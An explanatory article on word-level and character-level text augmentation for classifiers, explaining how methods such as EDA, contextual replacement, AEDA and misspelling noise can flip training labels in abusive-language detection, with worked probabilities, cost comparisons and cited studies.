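# Word-level text augmentation and the label-flipping problem

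## Text classifiers, training labels and edited copies

Word-level text augmentation enlarges a text classifier's training set with edited copies of the sentences already in it. A program makes each copy by replacing a word with a synonym, deleting a word or misspelling one. The copy keeps the original's label, and nobody checks whether it still fits. This takes almost no effort and often does no harm. But some words determine the label, and changing one can make the copy's label wrong. The problem is easy to see when detecting abusive posts, where a single word often determines whether a post is abusive.

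### How a classifier learns

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam. Most classifiers first output a number. *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (Mou and Lee, 2024) describes a detector that outputs the probability that a post is hate speech. A threshold, usually one half, turns the probability into a decision.

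People label a collection of texts, and a training program fits the classifier to them in small steps, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The classifier splits a sentence into words or pieces of words and looks up a word vector for each, a list of a hundred or more numbers. Words with similar surroundings have similar vectors, even when their meanings differ, as with "love" and "hate". The classifier's network combines the vectors into a probability. The training program measures the gap between that probability and the label, then shifts the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, in the direction that shrinks the gap. If the label is wrong, the weights shift in the wrong direction.

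Most developers now start from a pretrained model such as BERT instead of random weights. BERT has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text by predicting hidden words from the words around them, and developers fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own labelled examples. Wei, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection with Deep Learning and Transfer Learning* that a network with 100 million parameters or more would overfit if it were trained from scratch on a small labelled set. An overfitted network memorises its examples and learns little that carries over to new ones.

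### Accuracy and F1

Developers score the finished classifier on a test set of labelled examples held back from training. Accuracy, the share of the test set that the classifier gets right, is nearly useless for rare classes. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) collected 1.6 million labels for 540,000 tweets from a single day and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across eight languages. At that rate, a program that labelled every tweet harmless would be 99.71% accurate without detecting any hateful tweets.

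F1 avoids this by ignoring the harmless posts that the classifier rightly leaves alone. It combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, with recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 29 tweets in 10,000 are hateful, and that a classifier flags 40 tweets, 20 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.50, its recall 0.69 and its F1 0.58. It makes 29 errors (20 false alarms and 9 misses), so its accuracy is 99.71%. A program that flags nothing has the same accuracy, but its F1 is zero.

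Macro F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a class with thirty examples counts as much as one with thirty thousand. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (Inoshita, 2026), a benchmark of augmentation methods, uses macro F1 for this reason. On a set of short texts sorted into 28 emotions, classifiers trained without augmentation commonly have a macro F1 below 0.20, even with 5,000 training examples.

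### Why labelled abuse is scarce

Nearly all systems for detecting online abuse depend on a labelled training set, according to Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), who examined 63 public training sets in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*. Online platforms hold far more moderated abuse than any university, but they rarely share it, for reasons of privacy, ethics and public relations. An earlier review cited by Vidgen and Derczynski found that most data sets in the field had fewer than 10,000 entries.

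Hateful posts are rare, so researchers who collect their own data have to label many posts to find a few hateful ones. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid crowdworkers $416 to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, or about 8 cents a comment. At that price, if 0.29% of tweets are hateful, someone sampling tweets at random would pay for about 345 labels, close to $29, to find one hateful example. A wider definition of hate helps only somewhat. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted attacks on political groups as hate and still found an average rate of 0.7%. Reading abuse all day can also harm the labelers.

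Developers therefore filter comments before annotating them. Hakimi and colleagues used a language model to discard comments that were not about immigration, which cut 278,000 comments to about 26,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 marked only 21.8% of the remaining comments as hostile. Wei and colleagues used a public set of 24,783 tweets, of which 6% were hate speech. Mou and Lee reached a near balance of 30,762 hateful messages and 28,693 legitimate ones by merging five data sets and taking only a sample of the legitimate comments from one of them.

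Hakimi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label comments for about a tenth of a cent each. Classifiers trained on its labels for the whole filtered pool beat those trained on the smaller human-labelled set. Such cheap labelling weakens the old argument for making edited copies that keep the original's label. But someone still has to write the guidelines and check the model against human judgments, and the specialists whom Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* expected annotation to remain important. Cheaper labelling also doesn't increase the number of abusive posts available to label.

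### From mirrored cats to edited sentences

Augmentation means adding to a training set new examples made from existing ones. It has been used longest in computer vision, where it is easy to justify. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when mirrored left to right, so a developer who adds the mirror image gets a second labelled example without further labelling. Wei and colleagues contrast images, which a developer can flip or rotate with almost no risk to the label, with sentences, whose meaning can change completely when one word is changed.

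Image transformations can also change labels. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) mentions character recognition, where mirroring turns a "b" into a "d" and a 180-degree rotation turns a "6" into a "9". But a developer can foresee these cases and ban the operation for the whole task. In text, the same operation can preserve the label of one sentence and change the label of another, depending on which word it alters, so developers can't single out an operation to ban. This is probably why *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) calls label-preserving transformations of text difficult to define.

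Developers used word edits anyway, because they take little compute and are easy to run in bulk. The best-known method is Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), a set of four simple edits from Wei and Zou (2019). Inoshita's benchmark of August 2026 still included it among the baselines.

All these methods rest on one assumption. Write x for a sentence, y for its label and t for an edit, so that t(x) is the edited copy. The label-preservation assumption is then:

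if x has label y, then t(x) also has label y.

The program does not test whether an edited copy still fits its label. It stores the pair (t(x), y), where t(x) is the edited copy and y is the label inherited from the original. A developer who makes four copies of each of 2,000 sentences ends up with 10,000 examples, 8,000 of which have labels that nobody has checked. When the aim is to add examples of a rare class, such as abusive text, most copies come from abusive originals, so the labels at risk are mainly "abusive" labels on sentences that may no longer be abusive.

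In *Learning to Compose Domain-Specific Transformations for Data Augmentation*, Ratner, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2017) called the assumption that edits preserve labels unrealistic and proposed a weaker one. They assumed that an edit may leave an example in no class at all but will hardly ever move it into another class. For example, distorting a photograph of a plane may make it unrecognizable but will almost never make it look like a car. They also reported a gain on one text task, extracting relations between named entities, so the idea is not confined to images. The weaker assumption seems too optimistic for abusive language, because replacing one word of an insult often produces a well-formed but harmless sentence.

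### One sentence, three edits

For example, annotators whose guidelines count personal insults as abuse would label the forum post "Ignore her, she is a total turnip" as abusive. Replacing "total" with "complete", a synonym from a dictionary, produces the copy "Ignore her, she is a complete turnip." The copy is still an insult, so the label it inherits is correct.

The sentence "Ignore her, she is a total turnip" is labelled as abuse. A program can blank out "turnip" and fill the gap using a masked-word model, a language model such as BERT that ranks words by how well they fit the context. "Stranger" fits very well, but the copy, "Ignore her, she is a total stranger", is ordinary advice, and it enters the training set labelled as abuse. This is a label flip, an edit that changes which label is correct, so that the inherited label is wrong. "Turnip" is a key word, meaning that changing or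 removing it can alter the correct label, while "total" is not. Wei and Zou concede that the original label may no longer be valid when a sentence changes significantly, but here changing one word in seven was enough to make it wrong.

A small edit can also make a harmless text hateful. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues found several harmless tweets that classifiers mistook for hate and that would have been hateful with a few letters changed, such as one calling emigration a catastrophe.

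The gap could also take "beginner". Some annotators would read "Ignore her, she is a total beginner" as a put-down, others as a remark about experience. Such disagreement is common even in unedited data. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The labels were not unanimous for 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. The crowdworkers had also highlighted the words behind their choices. On posts that split them between "hateful" and "offensive", 73.1% of the pairs who disagreed had highlighted substantially overlapping words, and some had highlighted exactly the same ones. They apparently read the post the same way but had different thresholds for calling it hateful, so carelessness does not seem to explain most of the disagreement.

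For a copy like the one with "beginner", "the correct label" means little more than the label most annotators would choose under the same guidelines, and three other annotators might choose differently. Calling the edit a label flip would be too strong, but it leaves a firm "abusive" label on a sentence that is no longer a clear case. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites work in which a significant portion of edited examples either no longer fit their label or divided human raters.

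### What a label flip is not

Much research on edited sentences concerns changes in a classifier's output rather than changes in the true label. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish the two using a classifier f and an imagined labelling oracle O, which always returns the true label. A label flip occurs when an edit t changes the true label of a sentence x, so that O(t(x)) differs from O(x), regardless of what f outputs.

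In one example, two questions ask the same thing about the difference between analog and digital systems. Changing "digital" to "digitized" in one question moved a fine-tuned BERT model from 92.2% confidence that the questions were duplicates to 92.3% confidence that they were not. The questions were still duplicates, so this is not a label flip. The edited copy inherits a correct label that the classifier gets wrong, which makes it a useful training example. Changing "difference" to "sameness" meant the questions were no longer duplicates, but BERT still classified them as duplicates with 97.6% confidence. This is a label flip, and the prediction did not change, so checking for changed predictions is a poor way to find label flips.

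In computer security, "label flipping" is an attack in which, according to the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, the adversary can change only the training labels. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) writes the two-class version as replacing a label y with 1 − y while leaving the text unchanged. For instance, an attacker might relabel some spam as legitimate mail to weaken a spam filter. In augmentation, label errors arise by accident when the text changes and the label stays the same. The shared term makes the literature harder to search, since Mou and Lee use "label flipping" for edits to significant words.

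When an annotator makes a mistake, the label is wrong before any program edits the sentence. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) uses the term "annotation error" only for labels given for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness or misread instructions, and not for honest disagreement over an ambiguous text. Label noise is the general name for wrong labels in a training set, whatever their cause, and includes annotation errors, poisoned labels and flipped copies. Augmentation can spread an annotator's mistake without flipping any copies. If an annotator marks a harmless sentence as abusive and the program makes four faithful copies, the training set contains five wrong labels instead of one.

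## How synonym replacement, insertion, swapping and deletion work

### The EDA recipe

EDA applies one operation to each copy, and the program picks it at random from four. Wei and Zou define the operations as follows. (Stop words are very common words such as "the", "is" and "of".)

- Synonym replacement: choose n words at random that are not stop words, and replace each with a random synonym.
- Random insertion: choose a random word that is not a stop word, find a random synonym of it, and insert the synonym at a random position. Do this n times.
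- Random swap: choose two words at random and exchange their positions. Do this n times.
- Random deletion: go through the sentence and remove each word with probability p.

Long sentences can absorb more edits than short ones, so the number of edits grows with the length of the sentence:

n = αl and p = α

Here l is the number of words in the sentence and α is roughly the share of them the program changes. A 20-word sentence gets one edit at α = 0.05 and two at α = 0.1. Wei and Zou's published program makes at least one replacement however small αl is, so even the lowest setting changes a quarter of the words in a four-word sentence.

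Wei and Zou tried α from 0.05 to 0.5 and from 1 to 32 copies per sentence. They recommend α = 0.05 with 16 copies per sentence for a training set of 500 examples, α = 0.05 with 8 copies for 2,000 examples, and α = 0.1 with 4 copies for 5,000 or more. Following this advice adds 8,000 copies to a set of 500 examples and 20,000 to a set of 5,000.

Some papers use EDA differently. Khan, Ma and Vosoughi (2021), in *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, trained a model to mark the toxic words in a comment. They found α = 0.1 too low for that task and settled on synonym replacement alone at α = 0.8, which calls for 16 replacements in a 20-word comment. Few comments of that length contain 16 words that are not stop words, so almost every word that has a synonym gets replaced. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) kept α = 0.1 but applied each of the four operations once to every patent. Two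 papers that report results for "EDA" may therefore have made quite different edits.

To see the operations at work, take this 20-word comment, which annotators would label as abusive: "We asked my cousin about the broken kettle, but he is a total turnip, so the office has no tea." With α = 0.05, each operation might produce a copy like these:

| Operation | Edit | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym replacement | "total" becomes "complete" | We asked my cousin about the broken kettle, but he is a complete turnip, so the office has no tea. |
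| Random insertion | adds "workplace", a synonym of "office" | We asked my cousin workplace about the broken kettle, but he is a total turnip, so the office has no tea. |
| Random swap | exchanges "kettle" and "office" | We asked my cousin about the broken office, but he is a total turnip, so the kettle has no tea. |
| Random deletion | removes "cousin" | We asked my about the broken kettle, but he is a total turnip, so the office has no tea. |

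All four copies still insult the cousin, so the inherited label is correct. Some are bad English, and EDA has no step to prevent this.

The operations can make the label wrong in different ways. Synonym replacement and deletion can both remove a key word. Deletion can also remove stop words, which synonym replacement does not change. Common stop-word lists include "not", so only deletion can turn "He is not a turnip" into "He is a turnip".

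Insertion keeps every original word in order, but the added word can make the label wrong. "Dumb" is a synonym of "dense", so insertion could add "dumb" to a harmless post about dense fog, and the post would keep its harmless label. Swapping only reorders words, but it can change who or what a word applies to. A single swap turns "You are clever, not silly" into "You are silly, not clever".

### Three sources of synonyms

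EDA takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense. Kobayashi (2018), in *Contextual Augmentation*, gives the example of "actor", which belongs to one set with "player" and "thespian" and to another with "doer" and "worker". EDA picks a synonym without identifying which sense the sentence uses. In Wei and Zou's example, "back roads" became "backward road". In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos, 2026), "traumatised refugees" became "shock refugees".

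Mistakes like "backward road" make a sentence clumsy but rarely make its label wrong. Using the wrong sense of a word can matter more when the word is an insult. "Dense" means both stupid and compact, so "My boss is dense" can become "My boss is compact", which is not an insult but keeps the label "abusive".

Synonym replacement with WordNet also reaches only a small part of the vocabulary, as Kobayashi notes, because few words have exact or nearly exact synonyms. Recent slang is likely to be missing from WordNet altogether. When a slang insult is missing, the program leaves it unchanged, which happens to preserve the label.

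Word vectors cover more words, because a training program computes them from raw text and needs no dictionary. The augmentation program replaces a word with one of its nearest neighbours, the words with the most similar vectors. These often include opposites, because opposites appear in similar contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors. The five nearest neighbours of "expensive" are "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", so a program choosing among them at random would reverse the meaning two times in five.

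Mrkšić and colleagues wrote a correction that adjusts existing vectors. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos(u, w), where u and w are their vectors, and then moves the vectors to reduce the sum of three penalties:

- for each known pair of opposites, max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the two words apart until their vectors are at right angles
- for each known pair of synonyms, d itself, which pulls the two words together
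- for each pair of words that were close at the start, any increase in their distance, which keeps the rest of the vocabulary roughly in place

With about 12,800 pairs of opposites and 31,800 pairs of synonyms, the correction took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive". This helps with sentiment, where labels often depend on pairs of opposites. It probably helps less with insults, because the harmless neighbours of an insult are usually not its opposites. For example, "clown" and "acrobat" are likely to have similar vectors, since both appear in texts about circuses. Replacing "clown" with "acrobat" in "My boss is a clown" removes the insult, but no list of antonyms contains that pair.

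Like EDA's use of WordNet, standard word vectors have trouble with word senses, because each spelling has only one vector. *Always Keep your Target in Mind* (2022), which compares programs that suggest word substitutes, includes a sentence about a garbage can for which the nearest neighbours of "can" were "could", "should" and "would".

A masked-word model avoids that mistake because it uses the rest of the sentence. XLNet, a language model that also predicts words from the text on both sides, suggested "dump", "bin" and "truck" for the garbage can. But nothing makes such a model preserve the original meaning. In a sentence about bad weather and having no phone, XLNet's first two suggestions were "electricity" and "internet". Both fit the sentence, but the human annotators all chose "telephone".

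*Always Keep your Target in Mind* also measured, on 2,010 sentences, how often a program's first suggestion matched one from human annotators. Word vectors alone matched in 16.8% of cases. Two older language models that saw only the surrounding words did worse, at 7.8% and 11.7%. When the researchers also scored each candidate by its similarity to the original word, the match rates for those two models rose to 28.0% and 32.0%. XLNet with the same addition reached 49.5%, the best result in the comparison.

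A mismatch is not always an error, because each annotator gave at most three substitutes and other words may have been just as good. Still, the gain from adding the original word is large, which suggests that a program that fills a blank from context alone discards the information most useful for keeping the meaning. But adding the word back can also bring back wrong substitutes. In the garbage can example, XLNet's suggestions again included "could" and "will".

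### Giving the model the label

Kobayashi saw it as an advantage that a language model suggests words that aren't synonyms. In the positive film review "the actors are fantastic", a dictionary can only provide replacements for "actors" like "players". A language model can also suggest "characters", "movies", "stories" and "songs", which differ in meaning but keep the review positive. The classifier therefore trains on more varied text that is still correctly labelled.

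This works for "actors" because the label doesn't depend on it. For "fantastic", the model often gives high probability to "bad" and "terrible" as well as to "good". Kobayashi's solution was to tell the model which label the sentence has. An ordinary language model estimates the first of these probabilities for a candidate word w, and Kobayashi's model estimates the second, where y is the label:

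p(w | surrounding words) → p(w | surrounding words, y)

Kobayashi first trained the model on Wikipedia articles, then continued training it on the labelled sentences with the label as an extra input. Given a positive label, the model replaced "fantastic" with words such as "funny", "honest" and "entertaining". Given a negative label, it used "tired", "forgettable" and "dull". It could also replace "the" with "no", its seventh most probable choice, which gives "no actors are fantastic". Kobayashi attributes this reversal to the label too, and it shows that a sentence's label can depend on a word as common as "the".

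The program draws replacements at random in proportion to p^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. When τ is near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable word. As τ grows, the words become closer to equally likely, so the copies vary more and the label has less influence on the choice.

Wu, Lv and colleagues (2018) did the same with BERT in *Conditional BERT Contextual Augmentation*. They point out that ordinary BERT could replace "good" in "this actor is good" with "bad" or "boring". Their version also takes the label as input, and they fine-tuned it to fill in one or two missing words per sentence.

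Label-conditioned prediction directly addresses the cause of many label flips, but it makes incompatible words less probable without excluding them. It also learns which words go with which label from the labelled sentences, and developers use augmentation because they have too few of these. A model trained on fifty abusive posts has little basis for predicting which replacements would keep another post abusive. The method also requires training or fine-tuning a language model for each data set. Wei and Zou designed EDA partly to avoid this, since they thought such methods took too much work for the improvement they gave.

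### Inserting only punctuation

In contrast, *AEDA* (Karimi, Rossi and Prati, 2021) leaves the words alone and inserts only punctuation marks. The program randomly chooses how many marks to insert, from one up to a third of the sentence's word count, and where to put them. Each mark is a full stop, semicolon, question mark, colon, exclamation mark or comma. For the comment about the kettle, the limit is six marks. A copy might read "We asked ; my cousin about the broken ! kettle, but he is a total turnip, so the office has . no tea."

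AEDA keeps every word in its original order, so it never removes a key word, but it can occasionally flip a label. "I love cooking turnip" is a harmless remark about food, while "I love cooking, turnip" addresses someone as a turnip. Such cases must be rare, because the punctuation mark has to land in the right place in a sentence that allows a second reading. A more serious limitation is that AEDA adds no vocabulary, so if "nitwit" is missing from the original training data, it will also be missing from the augmented data.

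Karimi and colleagues compared AEDA with EDA on five classification tasks. On average, AEDA raised accuracy at every training set size, while EDA raised it for 500 sentences and lowered it for 2,000 or more. They attribute the drop to misleading examples produced by deletion and substitution. That is plausible, but they did not check whether the copies' labels were still correct. They also made 16 copies of each sentence at every size, four times what Wei and Zou recommend for the larger sets, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to EDA.

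### How often a copy hits a key word

Suppose a sentence has exactly one key word, and a copy "hits" that word if the word is replaced or deleted in the copy. In the comment about the kettle, the key word is "turnip". The comment has 20 words, of which 8 are not stop words: "asked", "cousin", "broken", "kettle", "total", "turnip", "office" and "tea".

With α = 0.05, synonym replacement changes one of the 8 eligible words, so each copy has a 1/8 chance of changing "turnip", assuming all eight words have synonyms. The chance that at least one of 16 such copies changes it is 1 − (7/8)^16, or about 88%.

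Random deletion with p = 0.05 has a 5% chance of removing "turnip" from any given copy. Over 16 copies, the chance that at least one loses the word is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. Deletion puts this key word at less risk because it spreads its edits over all 20 words.

EDA mixes the four operations, and insertion and swapping never remove a word. If each operation is equally likely, the chance that a copy hits the key word is (1/8 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4, or about 4.4%. Sixteen copies then include at least one hit with probability of about 51%. The same calculation for all the recommended settings gives:

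| Training examples | α | Copies per sentence | Synonym replacement only | Deletion only | EDA's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 16 | 88% | 56% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 8 | 66% | 34% | 30% |
| 5,000 or more | 0.1 | 4 | 68% | 34% | 31% |

These percentages are the share of originals that would have at least one damaged copy. The share of all copies that are damaged depends only on α, and doubling α doubles it, from about 4.4% to about 8.8% for EDA's mix. If every sentence were like the one about the kettle, a developer with 500 examples would get about 350 damaged copies among 8,000, and a developer with 5,000 examples would get about 1,750 among 20,000. The larger training set would have a larger share of damaged copies, despite having fewer copies per sentence.

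Short insults are much more likely to have their key word replaced. In "You are a turnip", "turnip" is the only word that is not a stop word. The program has to make at least one replacement, so synonym replacement changes "turnip" in every copy if the dictionary has a synonym for it.

Xiang and colleagues make a common argument for random deletion, that key words are unlikely to be deleted because they make up a small part of a sentence. This is true of a single copy but much less so of a batch. Their program removed stop words, then made several copies of each sentence, each missing a different word. One of their example sentences has 19 words left after stop words are removed. With nine copies, their initial setting, the chance that some copy lacks a given word is 9/19, or 47%. With three copies, the setting that worked better for them, it is 16%. Condescension often depends on the tone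 of a whole passage, so deleting one word may do less harm to a condescending passage than to an insult that rests on a single word.

A hit does not always flip the label. If "potato" replaces "turnip", the comment still insults the cousin, but if "beginner" replaces it, the comment becomes harmless. Deleting "turnip" leaves "he is a total, so the office has no tea", which annotators might label either way. A sentence with a second insult stays abusive after losing the first. The percentages above therefore overstate how often labels become wrong in sentences with one key word, and people would have to read the copies to find out by how much.

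### What the copies cost

EDA needs no annotators and no trained model. Apart from a standard programming library, the only download it needs is WordNet. Wei and Zou say it can process any text classification data set in less than five minutes. In *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning*, Mayaleh and Mayaleh (2026) used EDA to make one copy of each of 5,000 film reviews, which took about two seconds.

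Word replacement can also produce almost any number of copies. *A Comprehensive Study on NLP Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection* (Jahan, Oussalah and colleagues, 2024) reports that replacing words with WordNet synonyms enlarged five data sets about 89 times on average, though it gives the figure as 78 elsewhere. Replacing words with their word-vector neighbours enlarged the data sets 99 times, and using a masked-word model enlarged them 43 times. With WordNet and word vectors, the program went through each sentence word by word instead of choosing words at random, so if a key word has a synonym in the dictionary, at least one copy will replace it.

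The main alternatives rewrite the whole sentence. Back-translation translates it into another language and back again, hoping to produce a paraphrase. Mayaleh and Mayaleh needed about 250 seconds to back-translate their 5,000 reviews, more than a hundred times as long as EDA took. They had first tried Google Translate, but its usage limits let them process only about 12% of the reviews, so they switched to translation models on their own machine.

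Back-translation often returns the same sentence or a near copy. The reviews of Mayaleh and Mayaleh had an average similarity of 0.9999 to their back-translated versions, where 1 means identical sentence vectors. In *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification*, Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky (2024) found that about 80% of their back-translations were duplicates. They made 15 copies each of 100 sentences per class, which cost about $3 with back-translation, $0.30 with replacement by a masked-word model, and $5 with paraphrasing by a large language model. If only a fifth of the back-translations were usable, each usable one cost five times the apparent price, which probably made back-translation more expensive than the large language model.

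The most direct comparison for abusive text is in *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026), which timed several methods as they produced 16,000 toxic examples. EDA took about 36 seconds, back-translation nearly 5 hours, and a smaller paraphrasing model almost 14 hours. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took a little over 10 hours and cost $1.90, while the older GPT-4o took 21 hours and cost $44.22.

Small open models are cheaper still. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 8B at 5 cents per million input tokens and 8 cents per million output tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. If each paraphrase of a short comment takes 100 input tokens and 30 output tokens, the 8,000 copies that Wei and Zou recommend for a training set of 500 would cost about six cents. EDA's price advantage has almost disappeared, but it is still far faster and runs on any computer without an outside service.

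EDA also has no safety training, which matters when the text is toxic. Li and colleagues note that large language models resist producing toxic language and tend to return sanitised or generic text instead. If a model turns an insult into a polite paraphrase and the paraphrase keeps the label "abusive", that is also a label flip.

With either method, checking the copies costs far more than making them. In *Human or Synthetic?*, generating one data set of text pairs for training language models cost $15.56 out of a total of $1,068.23. Most of the rest apparently paid for a larger model to judge the results. Human checking costs even more. Checking 8,000 edited copies would cost $640 at the 8 cents a comment that Hakimi and colleagues paid their crowdworkers.

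## Character noise: misspellings as training data

Checking edited copies takes a lot of work, so edits that rarely make a label wrong are useful. Character noise comes close to meeting that standard. It changes letters inside words, turning "Ignore her, she is a total turnip" into "Ignore her, she is a total trunip". Readers still recognise the insult, so the original label remains correct, but the classifier receives unfamiliar input.

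### How a program misspells a word

Five operations are common:

| Operation | What the program does | "turnip" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | exchanges two neighbouring letters | trunip |
| Drop | removes a letter | turip |
| Insertion | adds a letter | turnkip |
| Keyboard substitution | replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key | turmip |
| Look-alike substitution | replaces a letter with a symbol of similar shape | turn1p |

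Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used all of these except look-alike symbols. They never changed the first or last letter of a word, because psychologists had found that people can read words whose inner letters are jumbled. They also didn't change stop words or words of fewer than four letters. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) still builds its typo benchmark from the same four operations.

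The simplest way to choose a word is to pick one at random. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates typing more closely:

1. It multiplies the number of words by a chosen typo rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
2. It picks a word w with probability √|w| / Σ√|w|, where |w| is the word's length in letters and the sum runs over all words in the text. Long words therefore attract more typos.
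3. It picks a position in the word, favouring later letters.
4. It picks a swap, drop, insertion or keyboard substitution. It swaps two letters only if a touch typist uses different hands for them, so "turnip" can become "trunip" but not "turinp".

After each typo, MulTypo halves the affected word's weight to spread the errors out. At a typo rate of 10%, the seven-word sentence about the turnip gets one typo, which has a 19% chance of landing on "turnip". Pruthi and colleagues' rules make only "Ignore", "total" and "turnip" eligible, so a random choice selects "turnip" one time in three. Synonym replacement selects it just as often, since it also skips stop words, but misspelling "turnip" usually preserves the insult.

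### Why the label tends to survive

Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 film reviews with misspellings that had fooled a classifier. The sentiment was intact in 48 of them, compared with 49 of 50 unedited reviews. The sample is small, but the misspellings seem to have had almost no effect on how readers understood the sentiment.

BERT's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), the multilingual version of BERT has a single token for "doctor". Swapping the last two letters gives "doctro", which the tokenizer splits into "doc" and "##tro", where "##" marks a piece that continues a word. The classifier then looks up two vectors, neither of which is the vector for "doctor". A misspelling can also produce a piece with an unrelated meaning. In *LiteToken* (2026), an extra "s" in "assembly" produces a mild swear word followed by the rare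 piece "sembly", which could plausibly confuse an abuse detector.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared how character and word edits change the tokens in five families of tokenizers. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word changed 1.0 to 1.7. They also report that character noise disturbs the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as word deletion at the same rate. This is partly because replacing 10% of characters alters far more than 10% of words (about 41% of five-letter words). When both kinds of edit disturbed the tokens equally, the word edit moved the sentence's vector about three times as far, apparently because the models recover some of a misspelled word's meaning from its pieces.

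Misspellings badly hurt classifiers trained on clean text. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on tweets with 15% character deletion, and its F1 fell by 21 points to 76%. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on clean film reviews and tested it at a typo rate of 40%. The typos increased the reviews' token count by 29.8%, and BERT lost 20.4% of its accuracy.

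Tang and colleagues kept the original labels, so unreadable reviews could explain BERT's loss of accuracy. But they gave the same misspelled reviews to PIXEL, a model that processes text as an image, and it lost only 3.5% of its accuracy. PIXEL was less accurate on clean text, but its small loss suggests most of the misspelled reviews still contained enough information to determine the correct label. The ones BERT gets wrong would therefore be useful training examples.

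### When a misspelling changes the label

The label stays correct only if readers can tell which word the writer meant. This fails most clearly when a typo forms another word. Deleting a letter can turn "Your brother is a pest" into "Your brother is a pet", which is odd but not an insult. Inserting one can turn "My uncle is a cook" into "My uncle is a crook", an insult that would enter the training set labeled harmless. Readers would see no sign of a typo in either sentence.

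Random edits are more likely to turn short words into other real words. Dropping an inner letter from "pest" gives "pst" or "pet", and "pet" is a word. Doing the same to "turnip" gives "trnip", "tunip", "turip" or "turnp", none of which is a word. Changing a very short word can also reverse the meaning of a sentence. A program that substitutes random letters can turn "He is not a fool" into "He is now a fool". Skipping stop words and words under four letters prevents this, but it doesn't protect "pest", and the classifier never trains on misspellings of short insults such as "pig".

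Numbers are worse still, because swapping two different digits usually gives another valid number. MulTypo therefore skips digits and number words. In *Unsure but Certain* (2026), a language model solved 76.5% of maths problems when they contained real human misspellings, which left the numerals intact, and 37% when they contained randomly swapped characters. Part of that gap probably comes from problems whose numbers had changed, making the stored answer wrong.

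Heavy noise can also garble a key word beyond recognition. If a program drops each letter with a probability of 15%, about 22% of six-letter words lose two or more letters. "Ignore her, she is a total tunp" still sounds like an insult because of the surrounding words, but "You tunp" could mean almost anything. Ratner and colleagues assume that a bad edit leaves an example in no class, rather than in another one. That assumption fits garbled words much better than replaced ones. The garbled copy still has a wrong label, however, because the program stores "You tunp" as abuse.

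Some unusual spellings are deliberate. In their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) mention emphasis, group identity, dialect and avoiding censorship as reasons. Suppose the members of a gardening club affectionately call each other "turnipz". Replacing the final "s" in "You lot are turnips" with the neighbouring "z" then turns an insult into a greeting, and a checker from outside the club would probably miss the change. Such accidents must be rare, because a random edit has to produce a spelling that a community already uses. People also misspell words to get abuse past moderation filters while keeping it readable, which gives developers a practical reason to train on misspellings.

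### Do artificial typos prepare a model for real ones?

The early experiments used machine translation. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained a model to translate German TED talks into English. They collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays, and substituted one for each word their collection covered, about 40% of the test text. The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

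| Training text | Clean test | Swapped letters | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.79 | 9.25 | 14.02 |
| Swapped letters | 32.66 | 34.76 | 13.37 |
| Scrambled words and keyboard typos | 32.03 | 31.57 | 15.59 |
| Real misspellings | 25.79 | 8.20 | 34.59 |
| Scrambled words, keyboard typos and real misspellings | 31.29 | 30.93 | 31.60 |

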